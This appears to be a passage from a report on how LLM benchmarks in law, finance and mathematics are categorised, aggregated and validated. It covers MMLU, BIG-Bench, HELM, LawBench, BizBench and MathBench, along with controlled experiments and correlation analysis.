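Progress was fast even within the year. In June, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model answered six or seven of ten research-level questions correctly in the second round of the First Proof test. Mathematical ability can also advance ahead of other abilities. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

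MathBench's college stage can hardly separate models that answer nearly every problem correctly. If two models can correctly answer 99% and 98% of college application problems, the expected difference on 300 items is three items, or about one standard error. If 2% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes will score 98% and may score lower than one that happens to give some of the same wrong answers.

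The gap between theory and application would also shrink as both scores approached 100. That could mean models had become equally good at both, or just that the application problems were no longer hard enough to reveal a difference. The college items remain useful for testing small models like those that scored below 15 on them in 2024.

Epoch AI has since moved to unsolved problems, which it sorts by how much a solution would matter to mathematicians. Its *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers.

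| Tier | Who would care about a solution |
|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | At least two teams have worked on the problem, which is at least ten years old, but no large research programme treats it as a priority |
| Solid Result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy to produce work of this standard regularly |
| Major Advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note |
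| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it |

These labels are not meant to identify the ability a model needs or how hard the problem will be for it. They also cover only problems whose solutions a program can check, so the collection leans towards combinatorics and number theory. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a newer set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

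Epoch AI retires each problem in the four-tier collection once an AI solves it, rather than giving models a percentage score. It estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept.

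## General suites: MMLU, BIG-Bench and HELM compared with domain suites

MMLU, BIG-Bench and HELM are the best-known general suites, meaning benchmarks that cover many fields. All three include some law, finance or mathematics, but their scores are not substitutes for those of domain suites such as LawBench and BizBench. The designers of the general suites sorted the questions for different reasons, and they combine the scores differently.

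### MMLU: 57 subjects in one format

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) sorts 15,908 four-option questions into 57 school and professional subjects. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the American medical licensing exam. Some subjects come at several levels. Mathematics, for example, has separately scored elementary, high school and college versions.

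MMLU sorts its subjects into four groups: humanities, social sciences, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and "other". The last group holds subjects that fit nowhere else or have too few freely available questions. Law is in the humanities. Economics is in the social sciences, but accounting and business ethics are in "other", so no group score corresponds to finance.

MMLU's published total is the share of all test items that a model answers correctly. The test set has 14,079 items, or about 247 per subject on average, and the smallest subjects have 100. A subject with 100 items makes up 0.7% of the total, but would make up 1.8% if all subjects were weighted equally. The weighting made little difference to GPT-3's overall score, which was 43.9% over items and would have been 44.2% with equal weight for each of the four subject groups.

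Subject labels are easy to check, but they don't separate knowing a rule from using it. Hendrycks and colleagues still saw signs of that gap in GPT-3. The model could state what PEMDAS, an acronym for the order of operations in arithmetic, stands for, yet it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Nine of its ten lowest-scoring subjects were scientific ones that emphasise mathematics or calculation. They suggested that GPT-3 picked up facts more readily than procedures, which is plausible, but a score for chemistry or physics can't confirm it.

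The MMLU paper notes that GPT-3 did better at college mathematics (35.0%) than at elementary mathematics (29.9%). This difference could be due to chance. If college mathematics has only the minimum 100 items, its score has a standard error of 4.8 points, about the size of the gap.

MMLU uses a single format, so its subjects are easier to compare with one another than LawBench's levels are. Comparisons between models can still be unfair, because developers can prompt them differently. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), a post by Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind HELM, gives an example. Google compared Gemini Ultra's score of 90.04% with GPT-4's, but had used a more elaborate prompting method for Gemini. With the ordinary method, Gemini scored 83.7%.

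### BIG-Bench: contributed tasks and keywords

BIG-Bench started from an open call for tasks that language models of the time couldn't do. More than 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks, according to *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025). They labelled their tasks with keywords such as "logical reasoning" or "common sense". A task can have several keywords, and the keywords are not arranged in a hierarchy.

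BIG-Bench's approach produces variety but is poorly suited to measuring anything in particular. Vintar and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench belonged in almost every category of the AI Verify Foundation's 2023 catalogue of language model evaluations.

The tasks also use different metrics, so BIG-Bench rescales each score before averaging:

normalised score = 100 × (raw score − low) / (high − low)

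Here "low" is the score for poor performance, usually from random guessing, and "high" is the score for very good performance. On a four-option task, a raw score of 70 becomes 100 × (70 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 60. On a yes-or-no task, where random guessing scores 50, the same raw score becomes 40.

LawBench could have used this method to make its multiple-choice and ROUGE-L scores more comparable, but choosing the high score for ROUGE-L would have been difficult. If good lawyers' answers to the consultation questions typically scored 40 against the reference answers, and poor ones scored 0, GPT-4's 19.7 would become 49, but it would stay at 19.7 if the designers used 100 as the high score.

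Many researchers have used only BIG-Bench Hard, a subset of 23 BIG-Bench tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the selection criteria, which excluded tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no scores from human raters, or a metric other than multiple choice or exact match. The criteria also excluded tasks on which the best model had already beaten the average human rater.

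These rules favour tasks that are easy to mark and were hard for models in 2022. They weren't designed to produce a balanced set of abilities, so anyone who wants categories has to find them afterwards. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) studied the tasks and listed eleven skills, including arithmetic, humour and reasoning about time, none of which is specific to a profession. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) used statistical models to look for abilities in the scores.

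### HELM: a grid with declared gaps

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) first drew up a scheme of what they might want to test, then chose datasets. Their basic unit is the scenario, which combines a task, a domain and a language. Answering questions about doctors' clinical notes in English would be one scenario. The domain covers the kind of text, who wrote it and when.

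HELM draws its tasks from the programme of a large conference on language processing, keeping those thought to matter to ordinary users, such as question answering and summarisation. Testing every combination of task and domain would have cost too much, so HELM aims to cover tasks and domains separately. It can therefore include summarisation and legal text without including the summarisation of legal text.

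The first version had 16 core scenarios and seven kinds of metric.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How good the answers are |
| Calibration | Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right |
| Robustness | Accuracy after small changes to the text, such as typing errors |
| Fairness | Accuracy after changes such as a switch of dialect |
| Bias | Uneven treatment of groups, such as how often the output mentions each gender |
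| Toxicity | How often the output is offensive |
| Efficiency | Time and computing resources |

Liang and colleagues measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of scenario and metric. Metrics other than accuracy sometimes led to a very different assessment of a model. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had the third-best accuracy on questions about stories, at 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% after small changes to the text. Overall, though, more accurate models also tended to be more robust and fairer.

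HELM tests skills such as reasoning and knowledge separately, in 26 further scenarios. These "targeted evaluations" are the part of HELM most similar to the categories of a domain suite.

All models got the same kind of prompt, but which model scored higher still depended on how the answer options were presented and scored. On a set of elementary science questions, Anthropic's model scored 69.6% and Meta's OPT scored 30.9% when the prompt listed all the options together. When the researchers instead had each model rate the options one at a time, and corrected for how likely each option was on its own, OPT scored slightly higher, 58.6% to 55.8%.

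HELM is unusual for its long list of what it leaves out. Liang and colleagues write that they had no financial, clinical, educational or customer-service data, and only one legal dataset, which they doubted was realistic. A high rank in the 2022 results is therefore not evidence that a model can work with company accounts.

HELM includes MMLU among its 16 core scenarios but used only five of MMLU's 57 subjects: abstract algebra, chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. The MMLU score in HELM's original results therefore does not cover professional law or professional accounting.

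### Ranking by wins

Liang and colleagues left open how to combine all these results into one number, but to compare models on a single metric, they used the head-to-head win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. In a scenario with *n* models and no ties, a model that beats *k* of the others has a win rate of *k*/(*n* − 1). Averaging over scenarios gives its mean win rate. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes this as a form of Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked lower.

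Win rates avoid the LawBench problem of averaging ROUGE-L with accuracy, since each scenario contributes only a ranking of the models. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a smaller version of the suite, chose them for this reason. *InstructEval* (2023) objects that a win rate hides the size of the differences. In the 2022 results, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 beat the runner-up by 38.9% to 38.5% on a set of trivia-like search questions and by 62.0% to 35.4% on a test of common misconceptions, but each lead counts as one win.

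A model's win rate also depends on which other models it is compared with. In this invented example, models A and B are strong and C is weak.

| Scenario | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 80 | 78 | 50 |
| News | 75 | 73 | 50 |
| Mathematics | 70 | 68 | 40 |
| Law | 40 | 60 | 45 |
| Medicine | 45 | 62 | 50 |
| **Mean win rate without C** | **60%** | **40%** | – |
| **Mean win rate with C** | **60%** | **70%** | **20%** |

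Without C, A wins three of the five scenarios and ranks first. With C included, A still beats both rivals in those three but comes last in law and medicine, so its win rate stays at 60%. B beats one of its two rivals in the first three scenarios and both in the other two, for an average of (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/5, or 70%. Adding C therefore puts B first, although the answers from A and B are the same as before and C is worse than B in every scenario.

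The new order is arguably better, because comparison with C shows how badly A does in law and medicine. But it depends on which model happened to be added. A third model that scored between A and B on stories, news and mathematics, and below both on everything else, would have doubled A's lead.

Win rates are harder for developers to game than average scores. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of MMLU's 57 subjects a developer would have to train on to put a given model first among 22. The median model would need 16 subjects with ordinary averages and 44.5 with win rates. A large gain in one subject can raise a model's average a lot, but it stops improving the win rate once the model beats every other model in that subject.

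Ordinary averages can also hide a poor result among strong ones. *Position* (2026) re-ranked 54 models on HELM Lite by their weakest results, and the new top five shared no model with the top five by average. On HELM Capabilities, a later HELM leaderboard that went back to averages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from fifth to twelfth because of a score of 0.28 on olympiad mathematics. For someone choosing a model for legal work, the law score matters more than either ranking.

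### The same dispute in three suites

MMLU's professional law subject covers torts, contracts, property, evidence and criminal law. In one sample item, a salesman ignores a "no trespassing" sign and is injured by an explosive buried in the driveway. The model must decide whether he can recover damages from the owner. Each option combines an outcome with a reason or condition, such as that he can't recover because he ignored the warning.

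A model needs to know the American rule on protecting property by force and apply it to these facts, so a wrong choice doesn't show which step failed. LegalBench's scheme would allow separate questions about the same dispute, covering the rule, the outcome, and an explanation that a lawyer would mark. A LawBench question would more likely be about the relevant article of a Chinese statute or the criminal charge, and knowing how American courts treat traps for trespassers would help little with either.

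Professional law was one of GPT-3's weakest subjects, with a score close to the 25% expected from guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a much smaller model, on about 2,000 extra law questions, and it reached 32.8%. Also training it on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases raised its score to 36.1%. They concluded that more legal text helps but may not be enough. Their experiment used a small model from 2019, so it doesn't contradict the much better results that Hu and colleagues later got with legal training.

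Questions outside law can also depend on a particular country. Vintar and colleagues cite an analysis in which 28% of MMLU's questions required culturally sensitive knowledge. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. Such a question is still about the same country after it is translated into Chinese.

The table compares the general suites with the four domain suites that earlier sections describe in most detail. HELM here means the 2022 version.

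| Suite | Basis of categories | Source of items | Format and metric | Aggregation | Language or legal system | What a score can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | School and professional subjects | Practice exams, courses and books | Four options; accuracy | Over items, or over subjects | English; mostly American law | The model can answer exam questions in a subject |
| BIG-Bench | Keywords, in no order | Contributors' own tasks | Varies by task | Average of normalised scores | Mostly English; no particular legal system | The model does well on a varied collection of tasks |
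| HELM | Task, domain and language | Mostly existing datasets | Varies by scenario; seven metrics | Win rate for each metric | English; little law | The model beats the others tested, on a given metric |
| LegalBench | Steps of legal reasoning | Lawyers' contributions and existing datasets | Labels, short answers and explanations; program or expert marking | By category | English; mostly American law | The model can do a particular step on problems of this kind |
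| LawBench | Three of Bloom's levels | Chinese exams, competitions, statutes and advice websites | Options, labels and text; several metrics | Over tasks | Chinese language and law | The model can do a particular Chinese legal task |
| BizBench | Component skills | Exams, company reports and MMLU | Options, extracted figures and Python code; mostly accuracy | Over tasks | English; American company filings | The model can find figures or calculate with them |
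| MathBench | School stage, and theory or application | Textbooks, exams and open datasets | Mostly four options; circular evaluation | Over stages | Chinese and English | The model can consistently solve problems from a stage |

MMLU's professional law score shows only how well a model answers questions like those on an American bar exam. LegalBench and LawBench cover more of what lawyers do, but mostly through separate task scores that readers should look at individually.

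### The same questions under two names

General and domain suites also share questions. Of the 877 items in BizBench's FinKnow task, 459 come from MMLU's questions on professional accounting, microeconomics and business ethics. MathBench includes MMLU's college mathematics questions and adapts problems from GSM8K, which HELM Lite also uses.

In 2023, HELM Lite added LegalBench, a domain suite, along with medical exam questions and translation. It used only five of LegalBench's 162 tasks, all multiple-choice tasks about legal interpretation. A good "LegalBench" score on HELM Lite is therefore almost no evidence that a model can spot legal issues or write legal explanations. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* mentions separate leaderboards for fields such as finance and medicine.

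When two suites share items, their scores will agree more than the abilities behind them do. Suppose a researcher wants to know if FinKnow agrees with MMLU's business questions. Let *M* be a model's score on the 459 shared items and *R* its score on the other 418. Then

FinKnow score = 0.523*M* + 0.477*R*

Assume, as an extreme case, that *M* and *R* vary equally from model to model but have nothing to do with each other. The correlation between FinKnow and *M* would still be

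0.523 / √(0.523² + 0.477²) = 0.74

All of this apparent evidence that the two tests measure the same ability comes from counting the same answers twice. The effect is smaller for MMLU as a whole because the shared questions are only a tiny part of it.

A wrong answer key for a shared item lowers a good model's score in both suites, and a model that saw the item in training scores higher in both. If a model would normally get 70% of the 459 shared items right but has memorised all the answers, its FinKnow score rises by almost 16 points. Its MMLU accounting score will be inflated too, so it can't serve as an independent check.

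If the designers say where each item came from, a researcher can remove the shared items from one suite and recalculate the correlation. For FinKnow, this means comparing MMLU with only the remaining 418 questions.

### Saturated suites and their successors

MMLU can no longer separate the best models in 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, partly by guesswork, that experts would score 89.8%, and Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% in 2023. BIG-Bench Hard is also saturated. In early 2025, Kazemi and colleagues found that leading models scored above 90% and that developers had stopped reporting results on it. Parts of HELM Lite are similarly saturated. *Position* reports top scores of 0.97 on elementary science, 0.96 on GSM8K and 0.92 on competition mathematics.

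MMLU has two main successors, both of which still sort questions by subject. MMLU-Pro (2024) offers up to ten options instead of four, which lowers the score a model can get by guessing, and includes more questions that need reasoning. For Humanity's Last Exam (2025), subject experts had to write difficult questions that the leading models of the time got wrong.

BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaces each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with a harder one. Its designers kept changing the tasks until two Gemini models both scored below 70% on every one. They also removed shortcuts. In the old task on geometric shapes, for example, any drawing with three line commands was a triangle, so a model could answer without working out the shape.

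Each new task is meant to test a similar skill to the one it replaces, though this is sometimes doubtful. In the old task on brackets, models had to close a sequence correctly, while in the new one they have to find the first mistake in someone else's attempt. A model could easily be good at one and bad at the other. For the task on logical expressions, longer expressions were no harder for the test model, which evaluated them with Python. The designers then put statements in words inside the expressions, so the task now also tests whether a model can judge if those statements are true.

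They also replaced the ordinary average with the harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/score. For scores of 90, 50 and 10, the ordinary average is 50 and the harmonic mean is

3 / (1/90 + 1/50 + 1/10) = 22.9

Because the suite's overall score is a harmonic mean, one very weak task can pull it down. In early 2025, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model scored 44.8%. The same paper gives accuracies of 23.9% and 54.2%, apparently from an ordinary average. A low overall score may mean that a model fails at a few tasks, and readers can only find out by looking at the scores on all 23. These figures are far too old to show what models can do in late 2026.

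HELM's successors are separate leaderboards. HELM Capabilities combines five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and one for following instructions. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) covers a single language, and its results resemble those for law-tuned models on LawBench. Models trained specifically for Arabic did worse than the other groups, while four general multilingual models with open weights made the top ten. Stanford CRFM suggests that the Arabic models' age may explain this, since the newest family dated from October 2024. It later reported a bug in the first version of the leaderboard, so the exact order is somewhat uncertain.

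Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* states that HELM stopped adding evaluations to its leaderboards on June 1, 2026, so the leaderboards will not include newer models. The software is still available, and researchers can use it to run HELM on later models themselves.

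## Experiments that change one feature of a task

Most of the category comparisons in the earlier sections use different questions for each category. GPT-4o did worse on MathBench's college application problems than on its college theory questions, but the two sets also differ in source, length and amount of calculation. An experiment can avoid these other differences by changing only one feature of the same questions.

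If a category measures what it is named for, supplying or removing that thing should change the score. For example, if a model gets a criminal sentence wrong because it doesn't know the statute, giving it the statute should improve its answer. The improvement should be small if the model already knows the statute but can't apply it.

### Adding the text of the statute

LawBench compares two versions of a task in which models predict prison terms. Both give the model the facts of a criminal case and the charge. One version adds only the number of the relevant article of law, and the other adds the article's text, which sets out the range of possible sentences. The table gives the scores of six models from 2023. For the last column, the prompt also contained a worked example.

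| Model | Article number | Article text | Change | Change with a worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.6 | 81.9 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| ChatGPT | 78.8 | 76.8 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen-Chat | 76.7 | 77.2 | +0.5 | −4.6 |
| InternLM-Chat | 63.2 | 67.2 | +4.0 | +3.4 |
| Fuzi-Mingcha | 77.2 | 75.5 | −1.7 | +0.1 |
| ChatLaw-13B | 76.2 | 73.6 | −2.6 | −1.3 |

Fei and colleagues conclude that most models can't make good use of the text, but some of the changes are too small to support any conclusion. The paper gives no standard errors, but if GPT-4's scores on single cases have a standard deviation of about 15 points, its average over 500 cases has a standard error of about 0.7 points, which is as large as its drop. GPT-4 and ChatGPT also ran at a setting that makes their answers vary between runs.

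InternLM's gain is larger, but it may have little to do with law. Unreadable answers score zero. If 6% of InternLM's answers were unreadable without the text and all were readable with it, its score would rise from 63.2 to 67.2 even if its readable answers were no more accurate.

The set-up also made the text less likely to help. Fei and colleagues put the article at the end of the prompt and truncated the end of any prompt longer than 2,048 tokens, so long cases lost the article first. They don't report how often this happened. The scoring rule is also generous (see the section on legal suites), so moving a prediction into the correct range may add only a few points.

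The comparison isolates the effect of giving a model the article's text as well as its number. It can't distinguish a model that had already learned the sentencing range from one that doesn't use the text, because neither model's predictions would improve. A better test would change the range in the article. If the model's predictions stayed the same, it wasn't using the text.

### Adding textbook knowledge

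Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 200 MathBench items, 60% of them theory questions and 40% application problems. They tested Qwen-72B-Chat with and without relevant textbook passages, and with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

| | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No added knowledge | 26.6 | 29.8 |
| Textbook knowledge added | 31.3 | 33.4 |

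The added knowledge raised the score by 4.7 points without reasoning and by 3.6 points with reasoning. With 200 items, each score has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the four scores came from separate samples, even the difference between the lowest and highest could be due to chance.

Both scores come from the same items, which makes the comparison more precise, but how much more depends on how many answers changed. A gain of 3.6 points is about seven items. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if the textbook passages corrected eight answers and spoiled one, but it could easily explain the gain if they corrected 20 and spoiled 13. The paper doesn't report these counts.

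There are two other reasons for caution. A percentage score on 200 items would be a multiple of 0.5, but none of the four scores is, so Liu and colleagues must have averaged in some other way. The items were also unusually hard. Qwen-72B-Chat averaged 77.2 on theory and 49.7 on application across the full suite, so it would score about 66 on the same 60–40 mix, and about 50 even if all the items came from the college stage.

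The gain was small given that the paper attributed about half of all errors to misunderstood concepts. With step-by-step reasoning, the model missed roughly 140 of the 200 items. If half of those errors came from missing knowledge, supplying it could have fixed about 70, but the net gain was about seven. Either the passages often lacked what the model needed, or many of the errors attributed to misunderstood concepts had another cause.

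Liu and colleagues report only combined scores for theory and application. Separate scores would have tested the taxonomy directly, since textbook definitions should help most on questions about definitions. Liu and colleagues also didn't try adding an irrelevant passage of the same length, so the effect of the knowledge can't be fully separated from the effect of a longer prompt.

### Training on one task and testing on another

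Training is a stronger way to give a model something a task requires than adding text to the prompt. If two tasks depend on the same skill, training on one should improve performance on the other. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B on different combinations of three BizBench tasks, two that require writing a program (CodeFinQA and CodeTAT-QA) and one that only requires finding a number (SEC-Num).

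| Training | CodeFinQA | CodeTAT-QA | SEC-Num |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 37.0 | 56.2 |
| The other two tasks | 21.2 | 49.0 | 69.9 |
| The same task | 62.4 | 86.5 | 85.7 |
| All three tasks | 66.6 | 78.3 | 86.1 |

Training on SEC-Num and CodeTAT-QA hardly changed the CodeFinQA score, which fell by 0.7 points, well within sampling error for 844 test items. BizBench's pyramid implies that this training should have helped, since SEC-Num gives practice in finding figures in company filings and CodeTAT-QA gives practice in writing financial programs.

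The gains on the other two tasks are too large to be due to chance. CodeTAT-QA rose by 12 points, or more than three standard errors, and SEC-Num rose by almost 14. SEC-Num improved after training on two tasks, neither of which is in its category, while CodeFinQA did not improve even though the training set included its own category. The categories are therefore poor predictors of which tasks require the same skills.

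Differences in format may explain some of this. A CodeTAT-QA program looks up each figure by its row and column labels in a ready-made table. A CodeFinQA program must first copy the right figures from a long document, so learning to look up labels does not help. Such differences might also explain why adding the other two tasks to CodeTAT-QA's training lowered its score from 86.5 to 78.3.

Training on a task may mainly teach a model the task's conventions, such as whether to answer in percentages or decimals. After training on only 500 labelled SEC-Num examples, the small model outperformed Llama-2-70B, which is ten times its size. Those examples are unlikely to have taught it more about finance than the larger model knew.

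Every transfer test used two training tasks together, so it is unclear which produced the gains. The untrained model also had three worked examples in its prompt, while the paper describes the transfer tests as "zero-shot". If that means the trained models saw no examples, the comparison understates what they learned from the other tasks, and training could have helped on CodeFinQA even though the score stayed flat.

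### The same questions with and without options

Experiments can also change the form of a question while keeping its subject the same. GPT-4 did much worse on MaTT's mathematics questions when the answer options were removed, and newer studies find similar gaps in other fields.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares multiple-choice and free answers to questions about the news. Three graders marked the free answers, and the comparison uses whichever grader gave the highest score, which minimizes the gap. Average scores were still higher on multiple choice, by 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 for GPT-4o mini. For GPT-5 the gap reached 32 points in Arabic, but each combination of model and region seems to have had only 25 questions, so the gap would be eight answers.

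Guessing alone would favour weaker models. With four options, a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest will score

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4

Guessing therefore adds 5 points for a model that knows 80% of the answers and 15 points for one that knows 40%, so changing the format affects the gap between models as well as their scores.

*LongAudioSpan* (2026), a benchmark of questions about audio recordings, compares five models' results in the two formats item by item. About 39% of the open answers were partly right.

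| | Open answer right | Open answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice right | 21% | 19% |
| Multiple choice wrong | 6% | 15% |

Even when models had chosen the correct option, they failed the open question almost half the time, excluding partly right answers. Options can also mislead models, as the 6% shows. On one summarisation item, all five models answered correctly in their own words, but four picked a more dramatic wrong answer when given options.

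*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often pick the right answer in popular benchmarks when the question is removed and only the options remain. Scores on such items partly reflect how well the designers disguised the answer. The paper proposes having models write their own answers and using another model to check whether they match the reference. This method changed the rankings of several models.

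These experiments isolate the effect of format, apart from errors in marking the open answers. None of the three newer studies covers law, finance or mathematics, so the gap may be a different size in those fields. But they suggest that format alone could produce a gap of 10 or 20 points between a category tested with answer options and one tested without them.

### From four options to 32

*LEXam*'s open law questions are different from its multiple-choice ones, so it doesn't allow a matched comparison of the two formats. It does, however, test the effect of the number of options. *LEXam* gave seven models 385 questions, each with five legal statements, and asked which statements were correct. It kept the statements the same and offered 4, 8, 16 or 32 possible answers.

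| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 | 51.6 | 45.2 | 35.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9 | 48.6 | 40.4 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6 | 36.1 | 28.9 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0 | 42.3 | 33.2 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o | 53.7 | 36.4 | 22.6 | 21.8 |

The designers take the decline as a sign that models rely on guessing and misleading cues, but it could also happen without any change in how the models work. Each option is a combination of statements, such as "1, 3 and 4". Five statements that can each be right or wrong make 2⁵, or 32, combinations, so the longest version lists every possible answer and a model has to judge all five statements correctly. With four options, a model can misjudge one or two statements and still answer correctly, because the combination it would have chosen may not be on the list.

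Suppose a model judges each statement correctly just over 81% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It will judge all five statements correctly in about 35.6% of questions, which is Gemini's score with 32 options. With four options, if it picks the one closest to its own judgments and guesses between ties, it will be right about 71% of the time. Gemini scored 68.6%. The calculation fits other models less closely, predicting 52% for DeepSeek-V3, which scored 58.6%, and 59% for GPT-4o, which scored 53.7%. Still, one would expect most of the decline from four options to 32 even if a model's legal knowledge stayed the same.

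The change in ranking matters more to anyone choosing a model. DeepSeek-V3 ranked third of the seven models when there were four options and last when there were 32. It led GPT-4.1 by a tiny margin with four options but trailed it by ten points with 32, a gap well beyond sampling error.

### New numbers in the same problem

A smaller change is to replace the numbers in a mathematics problem, which leaves the method and the form of the answer the same. *UGMathBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 5,062 problems from a university's online homework system, which gives students different numbers to discourage copying. It tests 23 models on three versions of every problem. Its main measure, effective accuracy, counts a problem as solved only if the model gets all three versions right.

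The table compares the two measures for some of the models, all from 2024 or earlier. The last column gives the effective accuracy each model would have if its three attempts were independent, which is the cube of its average accuracy.

| Model | Average accuracy | All three right | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 68.0 | 56.3 | 31.4 |
| GPT-4o | 60.4 | 49.9 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2-Math-72B | 57.0 | 45.9 | 18.5 |
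| Claude 3 Opus | 49.5 | 37.0 | 12.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.6 | 4.4 | 0.1 |

The models were far more consistent across versions than independent attempts would be, but most still scored 10 to 13 points lower when they had to solve every version. Xu and colleagues call this drop the reasoning gap and argue that a model that truly reasons would have no gap.

That standard is too strict, because a solver can understand a method and still make arithmetic mistakes. If o1-mini knew how to solve 75% of the problems and made mistakes in 9% of its attempts at them, it would get almost exactly the two scores in the table. Calculation errors were the largest group in a sample of its mistakes. Students also make mistakes on problems they can solve, and their accuracy on a sample of 100 problems was 56.5% on the first attempt and 96.1% on the last. Xu and colleagues don't report how often students solved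 one version and failed another, so we can't compare the model's gap with a human one.

A small gap can also reflect a low average score. DeepSeek-MoE-16B had the smallest gap, 3.9 points, but it averaged only 5.8%, so its score could not fall much.

New numbers should also expose memorised answers, because a model that had learned the answers to one version would do better on that version than on the others. o1-mini scored between 67.9% and 68.1% on all three, so there is no sign that it had memorised answers. When Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on part of one version, the gap between versions grew from 3.4 points with 5% of the problems to 4.6 with 20%. Memorising a fifth of one version could have added up to 6.7 points, so the gap is a fairly weak detector of contamination. It can't detect a memorised method, since the same method works for every version.

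### Where the 81% and 43% come from

*DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) reports results from a benchmark for repairing faulty computer programs, in which models scored 81% at the "remember" level of Bloom's taxonomy but only 43% at the "apply" level. The gap seems to show the difference between memory and application that Bloom's levels predict, and the paper concludes that good recall doesn't predict flexible use of knowledge. However, the figures don't cover law, finance or mathematics, and the paper credits the benchmark to the wrong authors.

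*BloomAPR* (Ma, Shin and colleagues, 2025) takes real bugs from Defects4J, a well-known public collection. At the "remember" level, a model repairs the original program. In the first version of the paper, the model repaired the same program at the "apply" level, but with its variables and functions renamed, so renaming caused the 38-point drop between the two levels.

A later version of the paper moves renaming to the "understand" level, uses "apply" for something else, and adds newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5-Plus. The table shows the share of bugs for which a system's repair passed all the tests, from the worst to the best of 12 combinations of model and repair software.

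| Level | What the researchers changed | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Nothing | 54–83% |
| Understand | Names replaced with meaningless codes | 22–58% |
| Understand | Names replaced with other words | 28–56% |
| Apply | A similar bug in a new, short program | 72–94% |
| Analyse | The same underlying fault in a real project | 3–23% |

"Apply" is the easiest level in the second version. Someone who read only the level names would conclude from the first version that models are much worse at applying than remembering, and from the second that they are better. The new "apply" programs, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are short and self-contained, so models probably score high on them because the task is easier.

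Renaming is the cleanest of these changes because the program still does the same thing and has the same bug. The drop suggests that models relied partly on having seen the original code. Ma and colleagues also found Defects4J projects in the training data of one model, and other models could reconstruct repairs from small fragments. But even a programmer who had never seen the code would find `total_price` easier to follow than random characters, and some of the substitute words were misleading. The experiment can't separate the effect of unfamiliar code from the effect of less helpful names.

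The "analyse" level changes far more at once, including the surrounding code, the software it depends on and the way the bug appears. The systems tested scored low on these repairs, but the scores don't show which of those changes made them hard.

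## Statistical tests of whether categories measure different abilities

Researchers can also test a taxonomy by comparing the scores of many models, without changing any tasks. If recalling the law and applying it were separate abilities, some models would be strong at one and weak at the other.

### A correlation from MathBench

Correlation is the usual measure of how closely two sets of scores agree. It is 1 when the scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. Four models from MathBench's results are enough to show the calculation, which starts by subtracting each set's four-model average from the scores in that set.

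| | Theory | Application | Theory minus average | Application minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.0 | 70.9 | 12.1 | 14.75 | 178.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.7 | 63.0 | 3.8 | 6.85 | 26.0 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 77.2 | 49.7 | 2.3 | −6.45 | −14.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7 | 41.0 | −18.2 | −15.15 | 275.7 |

The products add up to 465.4. The squared differences add up to 497.4 for theory and 535.6 for application, so the correlation is

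465.4 / √(497.4 × 535.6) = 0.90

Qwen-72B-Chat is the only model that scores above average in one category and below average in the other, with theory its stronger category and application its weaker one. MathBench would need many more models with this kind of split to show two separate abilities. The rank correlation between theory and application scores across all 29 models is 0.96, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.92 to 0.98 if the models are independent.

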